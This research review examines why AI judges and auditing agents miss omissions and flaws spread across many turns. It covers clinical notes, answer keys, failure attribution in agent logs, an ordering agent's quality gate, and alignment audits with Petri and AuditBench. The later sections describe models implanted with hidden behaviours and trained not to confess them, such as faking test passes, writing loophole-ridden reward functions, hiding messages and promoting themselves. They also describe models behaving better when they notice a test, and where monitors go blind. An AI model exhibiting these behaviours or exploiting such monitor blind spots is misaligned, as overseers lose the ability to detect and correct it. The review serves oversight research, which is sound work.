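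Both methods' false-alarm rates rose on notes from commercial scribes. The researchers tested 87 notes with a verified omission and 174 in which a panel of models had found nothing wrong. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of those false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed, but a hospital would still have to reset the threshold using its own notes.

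### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods failed when the deleted fact also appeared in another part of the note. One consultation note recorded an examination finding in both the examination section and the doctor's overall impression. The researchers deleted it from the examination section, which then read as if the doctor had found nothing, while the impression still relied on the finding.

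In 57 notes, the finding still appeared somewhere, so a judge checking whether it was anywhere in the note would correctly find it. The pipeline flagged none of these notes. The single prompt flagged four, which is about its false-alarm rate on clean notes, but it flagged 80 of the 150 notes from which the researchers had removed every trace of the finding.

Whether these notes are seriously flawed is debatable. A reader who finishes the note can often still learn the fact. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the remaining mention was under a different heading, so a colleague who read only the examination section would miss it.

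The flaw is partly distributed because it lies in the disagreement between two sections. A checklist could cover it with an item for checking whether each fact appears in the section where it belongs. The researchers propose such a checklist but didn't test it.

### How physicians compare

People don't seem to share the LLM judges' particular difficulty with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians missed most errors of both kinds, catching about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

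The physicians worked without the source document and reviewed messages rather than clinical notes, so the figures can't show whether people or models find more omissions. The paper cites other human studies with detection rates as high as 92%, though the higher rates come from easier tasks.

The evidence on AI judges is also mixed. The paper cites one result on clinical judges that points the other way, and a 2026 study by DeLucia and colleagues that supports the paper, finding that judges of completeness in medical chatbots' answers did little better than chance. However, most of the comments OpenAI's early critics wrote were about things missing from summaries. It may have helped that the summaries had a stated topic, which gave the critics a fairly good idea of what should be there.

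### Missing entries in answer keys

A reviewer of an answer key has no transcript to build a list from. Chen and colleagues, who argued that omissions lack a short proof, also tested how well models find omissions. Each of their 240 answer keys listed the words that, according to the dictionary database WordNet, fit a definition and an example sentence. The reviewer saw the correct key, a key with two wrong words added, or one with two correct words removed, and then named any words to remove or add.

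Two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The 72B version found 37.5% of the missing words, but it also proposed an average of 5.5 unnecessary additions to each correct key, compared with about 1.1 for the smaller models. Some of these additions may have been good synonyms that WordNet lacks.

False alarms matter even more for GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues tested it on the same synonym keys and on a simpler task, where it saw 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". They measured how often it caught a planted error, then subtracted how often it proposed the same kind of edit to a correct key.

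| Planted error | Caught | Same kind of edit on a correct key | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word, simple rule | 94.3% | 64.0% | +30.3 |
| Missing word, simple rule | 63.6% | 54.4% | +9.2 |
| Wrong word, synonyms | 85.8% | 65.4% | +20.4 |
| Missing word, synonyms | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 |

The result for missing words under a simple rule is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 19.7 points. On synonyms, GPT-5.1 was more likely to add something to a complete key than to restore a missing word.

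This subtraction probably understates how well reviewers detect omissions. Any addition to a correct key counts as a false alarm, but only the exact missing word counts as a detection. Adding random words would almost never produce a particular synonym, so GPT-5.1's 57% detection rate is unlikely to be luck. It evidently found many of the missing words, but a person using its suggestions would have had to separate them from many bad ones.

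The review condition was also hard. On synonyms, the reviewer had only the draft key, with no list of candidates, count of the correct answers or checklist of categories to cover. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding any of these might narrow the gap, as might using several reviewers or a search tool. The reply format did not allow a general warning that the key looked too short, so a reviewer who suspected this had to guess a word or say nothing.

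Reasoning may help when there is a clear rule. In a related task, GPT-5.1 had to list every word that fit a simple rule. Its F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.98 when it could reason, presumably because it could test one word at a time. Chen and colleagues didn't report the same comparison for reviewing keys.

They also describe an assessment system for schools in which models wrote and reviewed the answer keys. A separate AI grader attributed 316 errors to missing answers and 33 to wrong ones. Over successive rounds of review, the number of wrong answers fell while missing answers rose. When asked again, the grader repeated only a quarter of its failing verdicts on these open questions, so the ratio of missing to wrong answers is a rough indication at best.

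### Records with a missing entry

Giving a judge a reference to check can backfire if the reference is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested this with 48 internet standards that newer documents had replaced. For each standard, the researchers wrote an answer that cited it as current. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other.

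In some versions, the judge also saw a line from an official record. When the record was correct, the four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 of the old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | With the incomplete record | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
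|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

With the incomplete record, the judges together missed 77 faults, and in 75 cases they raised no objection at all. The researchers repeated the test after deleting a different random half of the replacements, and every judge again did worse. Across the 36 distinct faults in the two tests, detection fell by 81 percentage points for Gemini, 61 each for GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and 31 for Claude.

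Labelling the record as unreliable largely restored detection for three of the judges, but it also brought back their false alarms. The test included 48 correct answers citing a standard that a later document had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to eight of these from the texts alone, to none with the incomplete record, and to eight again when the record was labelled unreliable. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing one against the other in each case.

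The reply format kept Gemini from reporting some of the faults it had detected. The original list of permitted objections had no option for a conflict between the record and the texts. When the researchers added one, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. They added the option late in the study and tested only one wording, but the results show that different models can pass a fault without objecting for different reasons.

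Here the omission is in the reference rather than the work under review, but fact-by-fact checking has the same risk. If the first model leaves an allergy off its list, the judge won't check the note for it. A designer could reduce this risk by keeping an ordinary judge that reads the transcript and note without the list.

### How much a rule could suppress

The simple judges in the clinical experiments had no evidence rule, so such a rule couldn't have caused their failures. Adding one would also have had little room to make them worse, because even the judge that ranked pairs best flagged notes with an omission barely more often than clean ones.

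An evidence requirement can suppress more reports when the overseer already knows what to look for. In ARGUS, the economics auditor, a strict evidence gate blocked reports of some omissions that the model could recognise.

The pipeline for clinical notes also provides some support for evidence requirements. It turns a vague question about completeness into specific claims, each tied to a quotation from the transcript. None of the experiments isolated the effect of the quotations, so the gain may come entirely from the list and the separate verdicts. But the quotations didn't prevent the pipeline from finding omissions.

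A rule that accepted only quotations from the note would still reject every omission the pipeline finds, because the missing fact appears only in the transcript.

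## Flaws spread over many turns of a conversation or a task

A flaw whose parts are many turns apart can be hard to report even when the record contains all of them. OpenAI left such flaws out of its work on CriticGPT, but later studies of AI agents have examined them directly. In one deployed ordering service, the automatic quality check missed nearly all of them, mainly because nobody had connected the check to the judge's findings. Benchmarks in which a model must name the step where a task failed give more evidence of what models can find, but their designers often leave out failures with no single cause.

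### The judge and the gate on an ordering service

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. The conversations came from a test program, not real customers. For each conversation, called a round, the program picked a scenario, such as a large group order or a cancellation, and ran it for five to nine customer turns.

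The company checked each round in two ways:

- A language-model judge read the transcript and gave a pass or fail on three points: the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. It could add a free-text note about a suspected bug.
- A gate decided whether the round passed. It failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule written in code. It ignored the judge's scores and notes.

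This was not an evidence gate, and the paper describes no rule that the judge must quote anything.

For comparison, a human analyst read every turn and tool call, and recorded a pattern only when the same fault recurred across several rounds, scenarios or languages.

In one batch, the analyst found 9 patterns and the automatic system caught 2 of them, or 22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 rounds, human review confirmed 23 defects but the gate passed every round, so its recall was 0%, with an upper limit of about 14%. The numbering of the rounds suggests that the smaller batch was part of the larger one. If so, the gate passed all of the smaller batch's rounds too, and the two catches probably came from an automatic log of low judge scores.

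Zhang, Wang and Lei also rated how well the judge caught different defects, and the ratings fall as the necessary context widens.

| Defect | Context needed | Does the judge catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented statistic | One turn | Medium |
| A reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| An invented price or total | One turn, plus the cart record | Low |
| An item in the cart that the customer never added | Several turns | Low |
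| An order placed without a clear confirmation, or a confirmation ignored | Several turns | Very low |
| The agent stays in escalation after the customer says "nevermind" | The whole conversation | Almost never |
| The agent loses track of which proposal the customer means | The whole conversation | Almost never |

In an example of the last kind, a customer asks for the total for a flat white, then how much caffeine it contains, then whether it is stronger than a latte, and then says "ok cool, just confirm my order". "My order" refers to a proposal three turns back. The agent may have changed the price since then without telling the customer, or lost the proposal. A judge that looks only at the last exchange cannot detect the fault, because the fault is a mismatch between the confirmed order and the earlier proposal. As with the grocer's almond milk order, two quotations would be enough to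 document it.

### Bug notes that the gate never read

The judge had written about many of these faults. The gate reported no failures in a set of 220 rounds, but in 125 of them the judge had added a note about a suspected bug. According to a keyword search, 114 of those notes described a fault with the confirmation or the cart, and the judge filed 113 of these under "brand voice".

The judge's form had no category for 15 of the 30 patterns the analysts confirmed over the whole project. These 15 concerned tracking the cart, enforcing safeguards, recovering from problems or customer safety. A better form alone wouldn't have changed the gate's result, because the gate never read the form. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had given no response. It passed all 144 rounds in which the agent responded and the judge wrote a note about quality.

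The report format and the pipeline are therefore enough to explain the gate's score of zero, without assuming a quotation rule or a weak model.

The notes also suggest that the judge itself could see faults spread over several turns. 114 notes were about the confirmation or the cart, where faults mostly take several turns to see, while only two were about product knowledge or tools and one was about tone. The ratings in the table seem to describe what got through the whole system, and the paper gives no counts for them.

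It is much less clear how many of the notes were correct. In a separate check, two annotators read 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 rounds and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8, so at least one annotator found a defect in 16 rounds, or 20%. The judge wrote notes in 57% of its rounds. If the two sets of rounds are similar, at most about a third of the notes could match a defect that either annotator found. The annotators also missed defects, so the true share may be higher. But if the notes had been connected directly to the gate, more than half of all rounds would have failed, many probably for no good reason.

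Zhang, Wang and Lei propose adding the missing categories, letting faults in those categories fail a round, and giving the judge the state of the cart before and after each turn. They predict that new categories alone would mostly correct the labels, and that the judge would need the cart data to catch many more faults. They haven't tested this.

The study covers one product from one company, where the researchers appear to work. The test program also favoured complicated scenarios, such as strict diets and cancelled orders, which produce more faults across turns than ordinary coffee orders. The batches were small, and a single analyst counted the 23 defects. Recall would differ in other products, but a gate that doesn't read the judge's findings will miss them in any product.

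### Correcting a defect rate for missed flaws

A designer who knows an overseer's recall and false-alarm rate can estimate how many flaws there really are. Zhang, Wang and Lei use a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If *p* is the share of cases that the overseer flags, *r* its recall and *f* the share of sound cases it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

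Suppose an overseer flags 100 of 1,000 conversations and catches 20% of the flawed ones. If it never raises a false alarm, 500 conversations are flawed, since 100 is 20% of 500. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations, the estimate falls to 333, because the 100 flags would then include 67 of the 333 flawed conversations and 33 of the 667 sound ones.

These figures are only an illustration for the ordering service. Nobody measured its false-alarm rate. The formula also requires the share of flawed conversations that the system caught, but the 20% is roughly the share of recurring patterns it caught.

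Zhang, Wang and Lei argue that no correction can recover the true rate when the gate reports nothing. That is right for this gate because its recall for quality faults is about zero. With *p*, *r* and *f* all at zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. If a better overseer reported no flaws, that would still be informative. For example, if a gate known to catch 20% of flawed conversations flagged none of 220, the true rate would probably be below 7%.

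The correction also needs a separate recall for each kind of flaw. If an overseer caught 90% of local flaws and 10% of structural ones, nine correct reports of each kind would suggest about ten local flaws and about ninety structural ones.

### Naming the step where a task failed

In research on *failure attribution*, a model reads the log of an AI agent's failed task and identifies the step that caused the failure. The usual target is the earliest error whose correction would have let the task succeed. Finding it often requires comparing distant steps, so failure attribution tests how well models handle flaws spread over many steps. It also requires the model to assign each flaw to a single step.

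Who&When, the best-known benchmark, has 184 logs of tasks that teams of agents failed. In 2025, the best methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on the logs with a plain prompt.

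| Model | Correct step, short logs | Correct step, long logs | Correct agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | 68% |

The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29. The percentages for the long logs are consistent with a sample of only 28, so a single log would change a model's score by 3.6 percentage points, and the ranking of the models is not very reliable. The gap between accuracy in naming the agent and accuracy in naming the step is more reliable. On the long logs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent more than twice as often as the right step. A report form that required an exact step would turn many of these partly correct findings into wrong ones.

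More elaborate methods help locate errors. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used information from which earlier steps, then trace suspicious steps forwards and backwards. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compared two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave a wrong count. The table was correct, but the comparison left out the film *Demon Slayer*, so the error at step 16 can be found only by checking it against the table from step 12. With the model GLM-5.2, this method found the exact step in 52.7% of Who&When logs, compared with 17.9% for a single prompt.

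The single prompt picked a step within three of the correct step in 68.5% of logs. Most Who&When logs are short, and a window of three steps on either side can cover seven steps of a nine-step log, so this result is less of an improvement over 17.9% than it appears.

Accuracy also falls as the cause gets further from its visible effect. In *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which models trace faulty data back to its source, GPT-5 found the cause 88% of the time when it was one link away and 67% when it was three links away. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 38% to 6%. Weaker models usually searched in the right direction but stopped about one link too early.

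A model's internal activity may contain more information about the faulty step than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the step in 48% of short logs, while prompting the model found it in at most 14%. This resembles the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between recognising a flaw and stating it. However, the classifier had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had not, so part of the difference may come from patterns in the labels.

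### An auditor that must cite its evidence

In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed web searches by eight open-weight models. The searches averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens. The auditor sees the question, the wrong answer and the log, and must name the critical step, choose one of six causes and propose a repair.

Their system works as follows:

1. Three prompts analyse the same log. One asks for an overall diagnosis, one works back from each requirement that the agent's evidence doesn't support, and one reads forward to find the first step on the wrong path.
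2. A further model call, the adjudicator, reads an outline of the log and the original messages around each proposed step. It chooses one step and one cause, and must cite supporting messages.
3. A final call writes the repair.

With GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor identified the exact step in 44.9% of cases, compared with 39.0% for the best alternative. It got the step (within a small tolerance), the cause and the repair all correct in 32.3% of cases.

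Liang and colleagues then changed one part at a time, using 300 of the logs.

| Version | Exact step |
|---|---|
| Full system | 49.0% |
| Three copies of the overall diagnosis | 46.0% |
| Forward reading replaced by another overall diagnosis | 45.0% |
| Backward check replaced by another overall diagnosis | 47.7% |
| Fixed voting rule instead of the adjudicator | 44.3% |
| Adjudicator without the outline and excerpts | 44.7% |

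None of these versions removes only the requirement to cite evidence. The voting rule removes both that requirement and the second reading of the evidence, and accuracy falls by 4.7 points. With 300 logs, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so differences of this size could partly be due to chance. The experiment didn't show that citing evidence harms an auditor whose task is to find one step, but it can't show how citing affects findings that don't depend on a single step.

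Knowing which step went wrong was of little use without an explanation. Liang and colleagues restarted failed runs of the model Kimi K2.6 at the step SearchAuditor had named. When they added SearchAuditor's repair, 17.4% of the runs reached the right answer. When they added only a general hint to think again, 5.6% did, fewer than the 9.4% that succeeded when started over from the beginning.

### Failures with no single step to blame

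Liang and colleagues started with 1,674 failed runs and discarded 431. They discarded a run if several independent errors were about equally to blame, or if the decisive evidence never appeared in the log. Other discarded runs had faulty questions, incomplete logs or answers that were actually acceptable. Liang and colleagues don't say how many runs they discarded for each reason, so the share of failures with no single cause is unknown.

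Similar choices are common. *CodeTracer* (2026) keeps coding runs with a clear chain of failure and enough evidence in the log. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) trains models for failure attribution only on runs with a single error. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) finds that most attribution methods assume one cause and one effect. These choices make scoring easier, but high scores are then weak evidence that a method can find distributed or emergent failures. A model trained on such data may learn to attribute every failure to a single error.

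Who&When Pro is built so that each failure has a single cause. Its designers take a successful run, insert one error and keep the result only if the task then fails, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. On a set of Who&When Pro text logs, DeFA found the exact step where the error occurred in 80.3% of cases, compared with 52.7% on the original Who&When.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show that inserted errors can be much easier to spot than natural ones. They trained a simple word-based classifier that processed each step separately. On logs from an agent that plays text games, it picked the faulty step in all 311 cases, while GPT-4.1 picked it in 58.8%. In one of these logs, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step records that the book isn't there. A person would need both steps to show the mistake, but the classifier identified the faulty step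 from its wording alone.

Xu and Gao also ran tests on a benchmark that mixes inserted and natural failures. The classifier detected 65.7% of inserted errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 detected 48.1% and 54.5%. Part of this contrast comes from subject matter, because all the coding failures were inserted. Among tasks of one type, the classifier's gap between inserted and natural errors shrank from 46 points to about 13, which could be due to chance.

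Experts often disagree about which step was faulty, even in real failures. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts looked for every faulty step in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to write code. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks underrated models by marking reasonable answers wrong. That is plausible, though some of the disagreement may come from experts overlooking faulty steps.

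Some failures have no faulty step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, and holds that only the participating agents together can be responsible for it. An overseer that must name one step will either blame a reasonable action or report nothing. Blaming a reasonable action is probably worse, because the report looks as precise as a correct one and leads the developer to fix the wrong thing.

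Letting overseers name several steps or decline to answer could reduce this problem. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators mark every step that contributed to a failure. If an agent keeps repeating a search that has already failed, they mark each repeat but not the first attempt. In *DataTrace*, GPT-5-mini named no cause in 60% of cases, but when it named one, it was exactly right 88% of the time. A direct test would compare a form that forces a single step with one that allows "no single step" on failures of both kinds, but none of these studies did this.

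### Checking each step and the whole run

TRAIL, another benchmark, allows several errors per log. Its 148 logs contain 841 errors that people marked by location and type. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) describe one log in which an agent had to find two numbers in a YouTube video but made them up. They checked the log both one step at a time and as a whole.

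| Problem | Step-by-step check | Whole-run check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's searches found nothing relevant | Missed | Caught |
| It repeated failing actions and wasted resources | Missed | Caught |
| It called a tool with badly formed arguments | Caught | Missed |
| It invented the answer | Caught | Caught |

Madvil and colleagues chose this log as an illustration, but it shows why an overseer may need both checks. A judge that sees one step at a time can't tell that an action is the fifth failed attempt, and one that reads the whole run can overlook a small error in a single call.

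Their full system combines the two. With GPT-5.4, 82% of the error locations it reported on general research tasks were correct, compared with 29% for a single prompt to the same model. On software tasks, the figures were 86% and 7%. These figures measure precision, so they don't show how many errors the system missed. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which built the system.

A single judge may do badly on long logs because it stops reading too soon. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, gave judges tools to read logs piece by piece. On TRAIL, where half the logs exceed 100,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 read about 20,000 tokens before it answered. When the researchers prompted it three more times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hadn't read, its score for naming the types of error rose from 0.482 to 0.543. Asking it only to reconsider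 raised the score to 0.488.

Even after the extra search, the strict score, which requires both the right location and the right type of error, was only 0.152 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.207 for GPT-5.5. On short logs, the extra prompts made the results worse, because the judge had already read nearly everything and often changed a correct answer when pressed.

Raj and colleagues think that judges settle on the first plausible cause. Requiring one good quotation could make this worse, since a judge that has found a cause it can quote has met the requirement and has no reason to keep looking. Their experiment didn't test this.

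### Counting over a long text

To detect an emergent flaw, such as the grocery assistant's slight preference for one brand of pasta, the overseer has to classify hundreds of items and count them. A model that can find any single sentence in a long document may still be bad at this.

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how well models combine information spread across a long document. One part joins many short texts, each easy to classify, into a long document with dates and user names. The questions ask how many items belong to a category, which users differ from others, or how the proportions changed over time. Almost every line matters, so a model can't answer by finding one passage. Most models scored below 50% on documents of about 128,000 tokens. The models could classify individual items well, so the researchers traced the difficulty to finding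 and combining the relevant ones.

Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tested GPT-5.4 on this part of Oolong and on RULER, an older benchmark whose tasks mostly involve finding specific items in a long text.

| Length of document, in tokens | 10,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Oolong | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
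| Random guessing on Oolong | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

GPT-5.4 found items equally well in the longest and shortest documents, but its score for combining them fell by a third. Sandlund used only 30 Oolong questions at each length, so the individual scores are rough, and newer models may do better. Neither benchmark requires quotations, so the drop comes from the model's weakness at doing all the counting in one reading.

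Designers can largely avoid that situation. Sandlund trained a much smaller model to divide a document among copies of itself, each of which read at most 8,000 tokens, and then combine their counts. It roughly matched GPT-5.4 on documents longer than 40,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues point out that a system could also classify each item separately and leave the counting to an ordinary program. The grocer could have the judge record the brand recommended in each chat and have a program count the records.

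## What alignment auditing agents report and how they are tested

An auditing agent that suspects a model of flattering people can test this in fifty new conversations. It can also lengthen a conversation, or change one detail and compare the replies, which should make structural flaws easier to find. In tests on models with implanted flaws, agents have found some structural flaws this way, but they have also missed many flaws, sometimes even when they had accurate evidence.

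### How a Petri audit runs

Petri is the open-source auditing tool whose judge adds quotations to its scores. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An audit follows these steps, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of the scenario to test. One seed tells the auditor to play a user near the start of a manic episode and see whether the target, the model under test, will support destructive plans.
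2. The auditor, also a language model, sets the scene. It writes the target's system prompt, declares any tools and sends the first message. In this scenario, the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account that night and drive to Nevada.
3. The target replies, and the auditor writes the next message or makes up the result of a tool call. They repeat this until the auditor stops or reaches the turn limit.
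4. The auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. The target keeps no memory of the abandoned branch, but the auditor does.
5. A judge reads the transcript, including the abandoned branches, and scores it.

The default audit described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* has more than 170 seeds, with up to 30 turns each, and the judge can score 38 dimensions of behaviour.

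Rollback helps the judge document one kind of distributed flaw, a difference in the target's behavior between two branches of a conversation. Suppose the target urges caution when the user mentions the savings account, but helps plan the same trip when the auditor leaves that detail out. One transcript contains both branches, so the judge can cite a message from each.

### What the judge has to cite

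The judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10, and for most dimensions a higher score is worse. The judge justifies every score above 1 and cites a numbered message for each claim, according to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*. It also writes a summary of the audit and a list of highlights, both with message numbers. In the earlier version of Petri, each highlight also included the quoted text.

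The judge has to cite evidence for a finding, but not for a score of 1. The documentation describes no step that discards a score with a bad citation, so this is a citation rule rather than an evidence gate. If the judge model refuses to score a transcript, Petri 3 records no score, according to Meridian Labs' list of changes. A user who counts only high scores could mistake the missing score for a clean result.

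HackerNoon reports that the first version's judge picked out highlights and citations before writing its analysis, so that it would invent fewer details. This order may also discourage findings that have no passage to quote, as with the locked notes in the summary experiment.

The citation rule still allows a judge to report omissions. In Meridian Labs' sample judgement for the manic-episode seed, the target gets 4 out of 10 for concerning behaviour because it helped plan the trip without returning to the signs of mental illness. The judge can cite the messages in which the target helped plan the trip and then describe what they left out.

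The list of dimensions probably does more to steer the judge away from omissions. Almost all of the 36 dimensions in the earlier version describe something the target does, such as blackmailing someone, leaking information or encouraging a delusion. Only a few describe something it fails to do, such as help with a harmless request. The judge can report other omissions under a general dimension for anything that "warrants attention", but that dimension doesn't specify which ones to look for. Judges of clinical notes did badly with that kind of open question.

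Emergent flaws can be missed for a different reason. Petri scores each transcript separately and, when a researcher runs a seed several times, averages the scores by default. An average can reveal a fault that raises the score slightly in many transcripts. But the grocer's assistant, with its slight preference for one brand of pasta, would get a 1 in every chat because each recommendation is reasonable, so its average would also be 1.

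### What changed in versions 2 and 3

Version 2 of Petri, from January 2026, dealt mainly with models that realise they are being tested and behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a classifier that flags implausible messages for the auditor to rewrite before the target sees them, and revised seeds that make the scenarios more realistic. Together, these changes cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%.

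The new, more realistic seeds hid opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation and among ordinary material, and some targets never noticed them. This was at least partly why several models' scores for unprompted initiative fell. A lower score after such a change could therefore mean that the audit had stopped testing the behaviour.

Version 2 also added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. For the published results, two auditors ran every seed and three judges scored each transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per target. Extra judges can correct one another's mistakes about a transcript, but no judge compares one transcript with another.

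In version 3, the auditor and target became separate components, and the project moved to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the target's real system prompt and surrounding software. Version 3 also works with Bloom, a tool that measures one chosen behaviour in depth. Bloom should help with emergent flaws if someone already suspects the behaviour.

### Anthropic's three auditing agents

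Before it released Petri, Anthropic built three auditing agents and tested them on models with implanted flaws.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find one model's hidden goal, using chat, a search of its training data and tools that read its internal activity | Succeeded in 13% of runs, or 42% when a further process combined many runs |
| Evaluation builder | Write a test for a behaviour that researchers describe | In 88% of runs, the test separated models with the behaviour from models without it |
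| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations in parallel and look for anything concerning | Found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours |

The three rates measure different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the agents. The red-teaming result is also imprecise because it covers only ten behaviours, which gives a 95% interval of about 40% to 89%. The agent found the seven behaviours with human help, since a person had to review the many possibly concerning transcripts it produced.

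The investigator tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Combining runs helped, though perhaps less than it could have. If runs were independent, ten runs with a 13% chance of success each would include at least one success 75% of the time. Real runs probably tend to miss the same things, and the correct run also has to be identified when the results are combined. Anthropic had developed the investigator on the same model used to test it, so its results may have been better than they would be on a new one.

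One of the investigator's successes resembles the pasta example. The target model recommended bottled water too often, which is hard to prove from a single reply. The hypothesis came from the target's internal activity and gave the investigator a specific behavior to test, which it then confirmed by talking to the target.

### AuditBench and its 13 sets of tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 implanted behaviours. The four models cover every combination of two ways to teach the behaviour and two ways to stop the model from confessing it.

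Each model was trained either on conversations that demonstrated a behaviour or on fictional documents that described it. Before the training against confession, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. The stronger version of the training against confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, as Sheshadri and colleagues report in a shorter account of the work.

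The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with a target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged that any prediction was right. The researchers ran each target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools:

- Ordinary chat, which was also part of every other set.
- Four tools that need no access to the model's internals. The agent could force the first words of a reply, have the target write the user's next message, have it continue plain text, or read summaries from a Petri audit.
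- Five tools that read or alter the target's internal activity.
- Three assisted versions of the forced reply, the user message and the plain-text tool, in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Forced reply, user message or plain text, used by the agent alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three tools with a helper model | 51.6–58.0% |
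| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Pushing the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent's success also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The tools that read or altered a model's internal activity helped on some of the easier models, but on average made results worse on models trained more strongly against confession.

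A prediction didn't need a quotation to count as correct, so an evidence rule can't explain the failures. The design is limited as a test of an overseer because every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses. The success rates therefore resemble recall and don't measure precision.

### The implanted behaviours by kind of flaw

The division of the behaviours below into local and structural flaws does not come from Sheshadri and colleagues, and some entries could go in another row.

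| Kind | Implanted behaviours | Detection, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Agrees with users' mistakes; writes code that fakes passing tests; invents citations; writes reward functions with loopholes; hides messages in synthetic training data | Agreeing with mistakes: 17 of 64 runs with chat, 41 of 64 with Petri summaries |
| Distributed | Becomes more peppy as the conversation goes on; becomes more defensive of inanimate objects; steers users towards emotional attachment | Attachment: reliably found with chat |
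| Emergent | Always flatters the user, but sensibly; subtly promotes itself; subtly favours Russia's interests; is sceptical of AI regulation; gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback | Flattery and self-promotion: reliably found with chat. Regulation: 1 of 16 runs with chat, 15 of 16 with the best tools, on one model |
| Absence | Withholds information that could help users harm animals | 60 of 64 runs with chat, 37 of 64 with Petri summaries |

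Local flaws, which one exchange can prove, weren't consistently easier to find than emergent ones. The agent recognised flattery more reliably than agreement with mistakes, which is a local flaw, even though flattery is emergent because each compliment is appropriate on its own. How often the behaviour occurred seems to explain this better. The flattering models flattered in nearly every reply, so a few conversations were enough to show the pattern.

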